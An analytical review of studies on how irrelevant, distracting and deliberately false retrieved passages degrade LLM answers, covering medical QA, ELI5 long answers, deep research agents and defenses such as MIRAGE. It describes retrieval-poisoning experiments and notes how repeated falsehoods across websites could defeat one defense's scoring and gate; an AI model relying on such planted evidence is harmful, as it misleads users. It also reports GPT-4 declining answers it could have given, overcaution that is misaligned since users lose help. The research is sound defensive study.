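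Llama's share of false claims rose from 6.2% with relevant passages to 14.5% with irrelevant ones, while GPT-4o's rose from 2.9% to 4.8%. Kim and colleagues call GPT-4o more robust to irrelevant evidence. Its increase was clearly smaller in percentage points, but its error rate still rose by about two thirds.

They also write that performance was lowest when the models relied on self-generated references. Their figures for GPT-4o contradict this, because claims with self-generated references were true more often than claims that cited irrelevant passages. Llama's figures fit the statement, but the gap was only half a point. GPT-4o's figure for self-generated references also rests on little data, since the model produced about one such reference for every two questions, or roughly 100 in all. If those references accompanied 200 claims, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, too large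 to rank GPT-4o's three categories with any confidence.

Llama's results show that an invented reference is weak evidence that a claim is false. Of the references Llama generated itself, 77% were unverifiable, yet 85% of the claims citing self-generated references were true. If claims were spread evenly across the references, about four in five claims with unverifiable references would be true even if every false claim had one. When a reader can't find such a reference, the citation is worthless, but the claim may well be correct.

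### Does the source explain the difference?

Because of the study's design, the table does not establish that irrelevant passages made Llama's claims less accurate. One reason is that a passage the study's test counts as irrelevant may still support the claim that cites it.

One of the annotators' training examples shows how this can happen. A passage recommends that people with diabetes limit sweets to once or twice a week, while the required statement is that they should avoid sweets. The correct label is "no support", because limiting sweets is not avoiding them. If a model advised a patient to limit sweets and cited this passage, the citation would be accurate, but the passage would count as irrelevant unless it supported another required statement. The "no support" label also covers passages that contradict a required statement. The irrelevant group can therefore include off-topic passages,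 passages that support minor facts and passages that disagree with the reference answer, and these could affect a model in very different ways.

Other researchers have checked whether medical citations support the claims they accompany. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports that only 54% of answers from GPT-4 with web search passed such a check when judged as a whole. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians read 300 claims and the evidence a model had cited for each. They found no support for 29.9% of the claims from a version of the model trained only on outcomes, compared with 5.2% from the full version. The sample deliberately included many suspect claims, so neither figure estimates the usual rate, but the gap suggests that training can greatly affect how well a model's citations support its claims.

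The physicians in *MedAgent-R1* also accepted more of the claims that required one step of medical reasoning than the automatic judge, GPT-5.5, did (82% versus 68%). One such claim was that a patient with an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) of 72 needed no change of dose. The cited text said only that the drug was not recommended below 30.

The comparison by source is also limited because nobody assigned sources to claims at random. The search probably finds relevant passages more often for common, well-documented topics, which a model is also likely to know from training. Claims with relevant citations might then be more accurate even if the model ignored the passages. GPT-4o may also add references from memory mainly on subjects it knows well, which would explain why those claims did so well. And a citation does not prove that the model used the passage. Showing that requires separate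 causal tests.

The completeness data allow a better comparison because the required statements are the same with and without retrieval. Kim and colleagues sorted these statements by what the search had found and what the model had cited, then measured how many appeared in each model's answers. Each cell in the table gives the result without retrieval, then the result with it.

| Required statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
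|---|---|---|
| A passage supports it, and the model cites the passage | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| A passage supports it, but the model does not cite the passage | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| No passage supports it | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

When the search found support and the model cited it, answers became more complete. The comparison between the first two rows is not entirely fair, since a model that leaves out a fact has no reason to cite a passage for it. The last row does not have this problem, because the search alone determines which statements are in it. In that row, Llama left out facts it had included without documents, and its completeness fell by 6.5 points. This is the study's best evidence that unhelpful passages do harm. The row contains about two thirds of the required statements, so it also accounts for most of Llama's overall 5.4-point decline in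 completeness. GPT-4o's overall decline was 0.4 points.

Disagreement between experts also limits how reliably the factuality figures can separate the categories. Pairs of experts independently labeled 972 claims and reached an alpha of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.64. Alpha can be low when nearly all claims are true, because two people would often agree by chance. If 5% to 10% of the claims were false, an alpha of 0.51 would mean that the experts disagreed on about 5% to 9% of all claims, which is several times the 1.9-point gap between GPT-4o's best and worst categories.

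Kim and colleagues reply that each expert judged all four answers to a question, so a strict expert was strict with every model. This is a good defense of the comparison between answers with and without retrieval, but a weaker defense of the comparison between sources, because different experts judged different questions, and some questions had many relevant passages while others had none.

Higher agreement is possible in medicine, at least on narrower tasks. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, three clinicians rated 750 outputs without knowing which system produced them, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85.

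The contrast between the two models is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues describe it as one between larger and smaller models, but GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B come from different companies with different training data and methods. They also sampled Llama's answers with more randomness. With only one model of each kind, the study can't separate the effect of size from these other differences. Comparing several sizes within one model family would be more informative.

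### Errors that retrieval introduced

Kim and colleagues also read cases in which the answer was less accurate with retrieval than without it. In one, a patient's level of the hormone prolactin was 28 ng/mL. GPT-4o called this normal without documents and abnormal with them. One retrieved text gave a normal range with an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, but that range did not fit the patient in the question.

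Another question asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time. GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, which the researchers consider too high for that question. Several of the retrieved studies used 400 mg as their standard single dose for adults, but they were testing other things, such as whether two versions of the drug act alike in the body. In both cases the numbers in the passages may have been correct, but the model applied them in the wrong setting. Checking whether the cited passage contained the number would not have caught the error.

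Some errors came from the search results. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search returned texts about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the character instead of answering the question. When a patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models, given no documents, correctly gave the length of the illness. When the prompt included passages about past flu seasons, both gave the length of the flu season instead.

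The poison ivy case leaves little doubt about the cause. In the prolactin and Advil cases, the researchers inferred the cause by comparing the answer with the passages. Both models sampled their words with some randomness, so a second answer to the same prompt might have differed. Removing the suspect passage and asking again several times would be a stronger test.

### Filtering the passages and rewriting the question

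Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search with two additions. The first is a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the model answers. Without training, GPT-4o identified only 32% of the relevant passages. Llama identified 57%, but fewer than half of the passages it kept were relevant. After training on 3,200 of the experts' relevance labels, Llama identified 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant.

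The second addition replaces the original question as the search query with the model's own step-by-step answer, written without documents. For a long case history, this focuses the search on the likely diagnosis, and for a very short question it adds medical context. On a set of exam questions, the filter accepted 32% of the passages found this way, compared with 13% of those found with the original questions. These figures are approximate because the filter makes errors. A wrong first answer may also lead the search to passages that resemble the mistake.

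The researchers tested the additions on five multiple-choice benchmarks, using up to 500 questions from each and 1 to 32 passages per question. The table gives Llama's accuracy without retrieval, its best result with ordinary retrieval, and its best result with both additions.

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
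| MMLU, medical subjects | 73.8% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical subjects | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The headline gain of 12 points on MedMCQA is relative to no retrieval, and ordinary retrieval with 32 passages already provided 9.2 of those points. The additions helped most on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval never beat the model on its own. On MMLU-Pro, ordinary retrieval did slightly better without them. The scores in both retrieval columns are higher than they would be in practice because the best number of passages was chosen after seeing the results.

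GPT-4o gained less with both additions, improving by 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve on the other three benchmarks, where it scored between 86% and 93% without documents and where ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy at every number of passages tested. Kim and colleagues suggest that engineers use a small test set to decide whether a strong model needs retrieval, or build systems that search only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient.

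The researchers also tried BM25, a retriever that matches words, and a newer model from the Qwen3 family that matches meaning. None of the three retrievers was best on all five benchmarks, but filtering and rewriting generally helped with each retriever.

All these tests measured whether the model chose the right option. The experts did not judge a new set of long answers, so it is unknown whether the additions would have restored the lost factuality and completeness, or led the models to cite better sources.

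### Expert studies with newer models

Later expert comparisons have used newer models, but they tend to rate whole answers or systems. Whether retrieval helps in medicine is also far from settled, since Kim and colleagues note that many earlier studies reported that it improved factuality. Its effect probably depends on how well the documents fit the questions, and Kim and colleagues used a very broad collection.

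*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* uses a much narrower collection, a German clinical guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. Three experts rated answers to 50 questions from six systems, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Only one, a RAG system, had access to the guideline, so its rating reflects both its underlying model and the guideline. The researchers therefore ran each base model with and without the guideline, but an automatic judge scored that comparison instead of the experts.

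In *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions*, Krump, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) also used lists of essential content, this time to compare eight commercial tools. ChatGPT compiled the lists from the tools' answers, so no tool could be penalized for a fact that all of them missed.

Newer models also make more claims for experts to check. *Med-V1* (2026) found that GPT-5 produced far more claims and citations than GPT-4o, although both produced fewer supported claims than human experts. At 20 claims per answer, the 800 answers in the 2025 study already required almost 16,000 judgments just to decide whether each claim was true.

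## Experiments on long answers with good, off-topic, false and no documents

In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, the questions with relevant passages may also have been easier, so the study could not isolate the effect of the passages. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model the same question several times and changing only the documents. Question difficulty is then the same in every condition, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the documents. However, researchers have to decide what a bad document looks like, and the results may not apply to other kinds of bad document.

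### Four sets of documents for the same questions

*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment of this kind on long answers from large general-purpose models. Earlier work had found that smaller models gave much the same answers with random documents as with relevant ones, which suggested that the models ignored their documents.

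The questions came from ELI5, a collection taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each question, the researchers assembled four sets of three or four excerpts, each about 100 words long:

- documents that people had found with Bing while answering the question
- documents found by WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained to search the web and write answers from the results
- excerpts from an ordinary Bing search for the question
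- random documents, which WebGPT had found for a different question

The researchers checked 20 questions by hand. WebGPT's documents contained enough information to answer 85% of them, compared with 50% for the documents people found and 45% for the Bing excerpts.

Annotators then judged almost 4,000 sentences from answers to 100 questions, with three people judging each sentence (alpha 0.71). The resulting dataset is called SALAD. When a model had answered without documents, the annotators compared its sentences with WebGPT's documents.

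| Model | Documents in the prompt | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | WebGPT's | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | WebGPT's | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| Alpaca-7B | WebGPT's | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | People's | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 23% | 6% | 71% |

Given the same documents, Alpaca wrote ten times as many unsupported sentences as WebGPT. Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to answer from documents makes it stick to them. That is plausible, but WebGPT had also chosen these documents itself and has 25 times as many parameters as Alpaca.

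The last two rows provide a baseline, in which more than a fifth of the sentences that the models wrote from memory happened to match documents they had never seen. So although 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences matched the documents, it may not have taken all of them from there.

The researchers used an entailment model to test how random documents affected answers to 271 questions. WebGPT's documents supported 34.0% of GPT-3.5's sentences when it answered without documents and 33.5% when its prompt included random ones. For Alpaca, the figure fell from 32.1% to 27.8%. The random documents supported about 5% of GPT-3.5's sentences whether or not it had seen them, so it took almost nothing from them.

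Random documents shortened GPT-3.5's answers from 219 words to 183, about as much as relevant documents did. GPT-4 often declined to answer, and its average answer length fell from 480 words to 37. The prompt included an instruction to use information from the documents, so declining was a reasonable way to follow it. But declining would have left a user without an answer that GPT-4 could have written from memory.

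### Where unsupported sentences come from

The last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely to be unsupported as the others. One possible reason is that the model has run out of material by then, since the answers tended to present information in the same order as the documents.

Chen and colleagues also examined 107 sentences that annotators had marked as unsupported, and judged 15 of those labels to be mistakes. Of the other 92 sentences, 77 contained information that was not in the documents, and 15 combined information from the documents incorrectly. For 50 of the 92, the documents did not contain the answer to the question, so better search might have prevented many of these sentences.

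Some of the added information was harmless. One answer correctly said that people can buy shares from a broker or through an online platform, though the documents never mentioned where to buy them. Combining sources incorrectly is more dangerous. In one case, the documents said that explosions produce larger P waves (the fastest seismic waves) relative to S waves than earthquakes do. The answer attributed the larger P waves to earthquakes, mostly in the documents' own words. This type of error made up 7 of WebGPT's 17 unsupported sentences, but only 8 of 75 from the other models. A model that keeps closer to its documents adds less from memory, but it can still combine them incorrectly.

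### True, half-false and entirely false passages

SALAD measures support, so it can't show whether the documents made answers more or less true. Eletter and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with "polluted" passages, which were on-topic passages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include errors. They used 766 prompts from four benchmarks: biographies, LongFact, and two sets of more general requests called FAVA and AlpacaFact. Five models answered each prompt with no documents, with 20 clean passages, with ten clean and ten polluted, and with 20 polluted.

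VeriScore then checked the answers against a separate web search, so the polluted passages could not affect the grading. The table gives the average F1@K for ordinary RAG. The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model | No documents | Clean | Half polluted | Fully polluted | Gain from clean passages | Loss from clean to fully polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 | 9.4 | 45.5 |
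| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 37.7 | 12.4 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 82.2 | 45.1 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1 | 46.6 | 30.9 | 2.4 | 41.2 |

Good passages help some models much more than others, but false passages harm them all by similar amounts. Mistral-7B, the oldest model here, gained as much from good passages as GPT-5-mini, so neither size nor age explains which models benefit. The losses from false passages differ by at most nine points across four model families, so switching from one of these models to another would do little to protect a system from them.

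Some figures are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. A second table has higher clean scores for Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks and a lower polluted score for Mistral-7B on one. With those numbers, Qwen's gain would be 6.8 points instead of 2.4 and Mistral's loss would be about 54 points, but the overall pattern would be the same.

The experiment's design also partly explains the similar losses. When all 20 passages contain errors, no passage can correct them, and a model can avoid the errors only by relying on its own memory over everything in the prompt.

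The half-polluted condition is closer to a real search and in some ways more worrying. Although ten true passages were still available, every model scored 16 to 27 points lower than with no documents. Replacing the first ten passages caused 62% to 75% of the loss in score that came from replacing all twenty.

Biographies showed the largest gains and the largest losses. Clean passages raised GPT-5-mini's score on biographies from 54.7 to 83.2, and fully polluted passages lowered it to 15.2. On LongFact, where the model scored 85.8 from memory, clean passages added only four points and polluted ones lowered the score to 50.6. Models seem to depend most on documents when they know least about the subject, which is also when they are least able to notice errors in them.

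Because F1@K also rewards quantity, a model that noticed the problem and wrote a shorter answer would lose points too. The rewriting was also sometimes cruder than the categories suggest. A "misleading" passage was supposed to contain selected truths, but the published example changes the hacker Kevin Mitnick's prison term from five years to three and gives the wrong year for his death.

### Larger models and longer reports

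All five models in that experiment are small or inexpensive. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, included GPT-5 in a simpler test. They asked each model whether various treatments work and gave it one document at a time. The document was a helpful web page, a harmful page written by people, or a text invented by a language model to argue for the wrong answer. A separate model judged whether each response reached the right overall conclusion. These are the results for 27 general health questions, asked neutrally.

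| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Invented text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

The pollution experiment showed the same pattern. A helpful page adds 9 to 30 points, but the difference between a helpful and a harmful page is 55 to 62 points for all six models. GPT-5 was no safer than much smaller models. The figures without documents come from only 27 answers each, so the gains are less certain than the drops from helpful to harmful pages.

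On 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments, harmful pages did much less damage. GPT-5 still reached the right conclusion 80.2% of the time with these pages, and 31.1% of the time even with invented texts. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models more carefully on COVID-19 because misinformation about it was widespread. The COVID documents also came from news sites instead of the general web, so they may have been less persuasive.

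They also found that models can stay reliable when helpful evidence appears alongside the false evidence. This seems to conflict with the half-polluted results, but the tasks are different. A question about whether a treatment works has one conclusion, so a good page directly contradicts a bad one. A biography contains dozens of separate facts, and many of the names and dates may appear in only one passage. If that passage is wrong, true passages about other facts can't correct it.

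Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested deep research agents, which search repeatedly, take notes and then write a long report. They ran two open-source agents with three recent large models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, on 100 research tasks. For each task they invented a false conclusion and added documents supporting it to the material the agents could search. They counted how often an agent adopted the false conclusion in its final report, rather than only mentioning or refuting it.

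Without the false documents, no report adopted the conclusion. With one false document, 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference: the rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. The documents' position in the search results also hardly mattered. How they were written mattered more. Reports adopted the conclusion 61.0% of the time when the documents were written like research papers and 37.5% when they were written like social media posts.

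Timing had the largest effect. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived at the start of the research, and in 85.5% when the documents arrived just before writing. Agents apparently have some chance to find better evidence during further research, but they do little checking while writing.

The models that ran the agents could recognize these documents as false. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked five models with search access, including the three that ran the agents, to check each document, and kept only the documents that all five rejected. A model can therefore reject a document when asked whether it is true and still rely on it when asked to write a report.

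Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they had to supply the documents as local sources, and an agent may reasonably give more weight to such sources than to a page it finds itself. Even so, it adopted the conclusion only 8% of the time when the documents came from institutions with little authority.

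False documents can also make short answers worse. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single false document lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and three other strong models by 66 to 88 points, even though the true records were still available.

### Why random text does less harm than false text

The simplest explanation is that a model can't build an answer from random text. When writing about the stock market, it can use sentences from an excerpt on that topic, whether or not they are true, but nothing from an excerpt about earthquakes.

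Chen and colleagues' automatic check with the entailment model supports this explanation. Fewer than half of the Bing sets they examined by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Yet adding the Bing excerpts to GPT-3.5's prompt raised the share of its sentences supported by those excerpts from 24.8% to 48.5%. The model drew heavily on on-topic text, even when it was not very helpful, and made almost no use of off-topic text.

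Losses were larger on biographies than on COVID-19, which also suggests that on-topic errors do less harm when a model has prior knowledge of the subject, although neither experiment tested this directly.

Chen and colleagues measured support using four or fewer random excerpts and models from 2022 and 2023, while Eletter and colleagues measured factuality using up to 20 false passages and mostly newer models. Neither study tested both kinds of text. The difference in harm between random and false text is probably too large to come from the methods alone, but its size is unknown.

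Even less is known about distracting passages, which contain no errors but lack the answer. They clearly make short answers less accurate. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), replacing a tenth of the random text in a very long prompt with hard distractors cut accuracy on one question set from 82.5% to 66.0%. Training can help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that training reduced a relative drop of 30–40% to 10%.

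*Reproducing and Analyzing the “Lost in the Middle” and “The Power of Noise” Phenomenon* (Samanta, 2026) compared the effects of distracting and random documents on three small models' long answers to ELI5 questions. When the useful document was in the middle of the prompt, distracting documents lowered the scores more than random ones did, which Samanta attributes to documents on the same topic competing for the model's attention. But when the useful document came first and the prompt also contained the reference answer, replacing random documents with distracting ones raised the scores, perhaps because the distracting documents supplied relevant vocabulary. The scores mostly measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so they can't show whether distracting documents made the answers less true.

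### Checking the passages against each other

Eletter and colleagues also built MIRAGE, a defense against false passages. It is based on the assumption that true statements tend to agree across sources and errors tend to conflict. Its four steps run before the model writes anything.

1. **Build a graph of claims.** The system treats each sentence in the passages as a claim. An entailment model compares sentences from different passages that share enough words, and links those that support or contradict each other. The system also searches for evidence against the eight highest-ranked claims, adding words such as "myth" and "correction" to the query.
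2. **Score each claim.** The score is *s* = ln(1 + *n*) + 0.5*t* + 0.3*r*. Here *n* is the number of claims that support it, *t* is a trust rating for its website (0.9 for Wikipedia, 0.5 for an ordinary .com site), and *r* is its search score on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. **Prune the graph.** The system removes claims one at a time whenever this improves the total, which is the sum of the scores plus the strength of the supporting links minus the strength of the contradictions.
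4. **Apply a gate.** If the remaining claims come from at least two websites and no more than 98% of their links are contradictions, the model receives the claims as a numbered list. Otherwise it receives no documents and answers from memory.

The table shows the scores for ordinary RAG, then with the defense.

| Model | Half polluted | Fully polluted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.9 → 83.4 | 39.9 → 78.0 |
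| GPT-5-mini | 54.4 → 80.5 | 37.7 → 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 → 71.9 | 25.1 → 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1 → 74.9 | 32.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 → 75.0 | 30.9 → 71.4 |

The defense slightly raised average scores when the passages were clean. The gate accepted 87% of the clean passage sets, 49% of the half-polluted ones and none of the fully polluted ones.

The answers in the fully polluted setting are therefore closed-book. They score 2 to 3 points higher than the original answers without documents, but the fallback prompt also tells the model to avoid speculation and be open about uncertainty. Eletter and colleagues caution against attributing this small gain to the evidence. With half the passages polluted, every model scored higher with the defense than it had without documents, so the defense did more than discard the documents.

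Other defenses still rarely do better than ignoring bad documents. The researchers tested ten of them with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B on all four benchmarks and at both levels of pollution. In 159 of the 160 comparisons, the defense scored lower than the same model with no documents. The one exception scored 0.02 points higher.

It is less clear why the gate works so well. Removing the test for contradictions lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on fully polluted passages only from 78.0 to 74.2, while removing the requirement for two websites lowered it to 57.3. The larger drop is odd, because the polluted passages were rewritten versions of pages from the same websites as the clean ones. One possible explanation is that the rewriting removed the web addresses. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to leave them out of the rewritten text, and MIRAGE labels any passage without an address "unknown". Eletter and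 colleagues do not say whether the rewritten passages kept their addresses as separate data. If they didn't, the gate may have detected missing addresses instead of false content, in which case it would do worse against false pages on real websites.

The researchers acknowledge that the defense also can't catch a falsehood that several sources repeat. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage separately, so its errors were unlikely to agree, but websites copy from each other. Suppose a true sentence appears only on Wikipedia, and a false one appears on two ordinary .com sites. If their search scores are equal, the true sentence gets 0.45 from the first two terms of the formula, and each copy of the false one gets 0.69 + 0.25 = 0.94. A single repetition outweighs Wikipedia's higher trust rating, and because the copies come from two websites, they also meet the gate's requirement.

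The false documents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were of this kind, with up to five institutions supporting the same conclusion. Their defenses helped only partly. Without a defense, 60–76% of one agent's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Telling the agent to verify important claims reduced this to 37–57%. Adding a second agent to check the finished report cut the rate to 15% with the model it helped most, but left it at 62% with another. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them as confirmation.

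## Experiments on which unhelpful passages mislead which models

Most experiments on unhelpful passages use questions with short answers, such as a name or a date. These answers are easy to grade, so researchers can compare many more models, prompts and kinds of passage than they could with long answers. But such questions usually require only one fact or a short chain of facts, and some of the results depend on this, so they may not hold for long answers.

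### When the passages are not enough

Tests of relevance usually compare a single passage with a known answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead assess the whole set of passages, using a definition that doesn't require a known answer. A question *Q* with passages *C* has sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*.

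Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage stating that Ali lives in Paris is relevant but not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. A search for the word "France" would find neither version.

To be "plausible", an answer only has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Passages that settle the question are therefore sufficient even if they give the wrong birthplace.

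Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether questions in large datasets had sufficient context. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text. Questions in the Musique dataset require two to four linked facts, and 55.4% of them lacked sufficient context, even though the passages came with the dataset.

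Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered well when the context was sufficient. When it was not, they tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. Claude abstained more than the other two but got fewer of these questions right. Adding passages reduced abstention in all three models, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini. The passages helped the models answer more questions correctly, but wrong answers also replaced some of the abstentions.

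The models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions or choices between two bands, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. In others, the passages gave one of the facts needed and the model added the next from what it had learned in training. For example, one question asked which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series, and the passages listed the actresses but not their roles. Joren and colleagues think the models got most of these questions right because they already knew the answers, but they also report that many correct answers remain after removing the questions that the models answered correctly without passages.

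A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose all those correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combine two signals:

1. A small model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
2. The answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct.
3. A logistic regression turns the two signals into a predicted risk of error.
4. The system withholds any answer whose risk is above a chosen threshold.

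With a stricter threshold, the model gives fewer answers but gets a larger share of them right. The method raised that share by 2 to 10 points compared with using the model's own estimate alone, and by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B on the HotpotQA dataset at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the sufficiency label added nothing. The method improves the choice of which answers to withhold, but not the answers themselves.

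### How distracting a passage is

Sufficiency does not depend on the model that reads the passages. Amiraz and colleagues measure something that does, the pull of a single irrelevant passage on a particular model. They give the model a question *q* and a passage *p*, and instruct it to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

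A score near 0 means the model almost certainly declines, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers from a passage that has no answer. A model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory would also produce a high score. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, so memory should affect all the passages' scores alike.

One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. When Falcon received the correct passage followed by this one, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

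The next table gives accuracy on one set of questions when the prompt contained the correct passage alone, with a weak distractor (score below 0.2), or with a hard distractor (score above 0.8).

| Model | Correct passage only | With weak distractor | With hard distractor | Loss from hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
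| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

In every model family, the larger model lost fewer points, but even the 70B model lost almost six with the correct passage in its context.

Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model, because scores from different models correlate, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.76. That claim seems too strong to me for the lower end of the range, where two models would often disagree about a particular passage, as Falcon and Llama did about the song. Model family also explains little of the agreement. Llama-3.3-70B's scores correlated as strongly with those of Qwen-2.5-7B as with those of Llama-3.1-8B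 (0.72 in both cases). All seven models are open and fairly small, so it is unclear whether the same passages would distract today's strongest models.

The features that get an irrelevant passage ranked highly also help it mislead the model. Strengthening the search with a reranker, a second model that rescores the top 20 results, raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the first few positions. But a reranker also brings more relevant passages to the top, so it doesn't necessarily make answers worse overall.

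Real search results were also more distracting than passages written by a language model. The top irrelevant result after reranking was the most distracting passage, or tied for it, on 52% of questions. A model-written passage on a related topic was the most distracting on only 12.4%. Experiments that use model-written distractors may therefore understate how much irrelevant search results mislead models.

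### The dispute over random passages

Cuconasu and colleagues found that adding random passages to the prompt can raise accuracy by up to about 35% in relative terms. The proposed explanation was that the extra text keeps the model's attention from narrowing too far.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Aliannejadi and colleagues first repeated the experiment unchanged. Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly with the correct passage alone, 48.8% with one random passage added, and 58.7% with 14 added. Adding 14 random passages improved accuracy only when the correct passage was next to the question. When it was farthest away, they cut accuracy to 35.5%. One distracting passage did more harm than one random passage, lowering accuracy to 42.8% even when the correct passage was next to the question.

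They then examined the models' outputs. The original prompt limited answers to five tokens and required NO-RES if no document contained the answer, and the software cut every output off at 15 tokens. Under these rules, Llama 3's accuracy with the correct passage alone was 14.6%, and 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a blank line followed by a reminder to extract five tokens. Its accuracy rose to 67.9% with 14 random passages because the placeholders became less common.

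The revised setup in the table below uses each model's normal chat format, allows 100 tokens, and drops the five-token rule and the NO-RES option.

| Model | Original setup, no random passages | Original setup, 14 random | Revised setup, no random passages | Revised setup, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
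| Falcon 3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 lost accuracy with random passages even in the original setup. For Llama 3, much of the gain came from a faulty baseline. With the chat format and the longer limit but the old instruction, Llama 2's accuracy still rose from 54.7% to 68.9% when 14 random passages were added. Without those passages, about half of its errors contained NO-RES. The gain disappeared only when the instruction was changed too.

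I find this convincing as an explanation of the original result, but it leaves two gaps. With a third prompt, which let models reply that they were unsure, Qwen2.5 still gained slightly from random passages (76.1% to 78.4%). The new prompts were also tested only when the correct passage was guaranteed to be present and placed next to the question. The practical claim was about ordinary search results, where adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2 from 18.7% to 26.1% with the original prompt. That comparison still needs to be run with a better prompt.

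In the revised setup, 14 random passages lowered the five models' scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points, so random text does little harm to accuracy on short answers.

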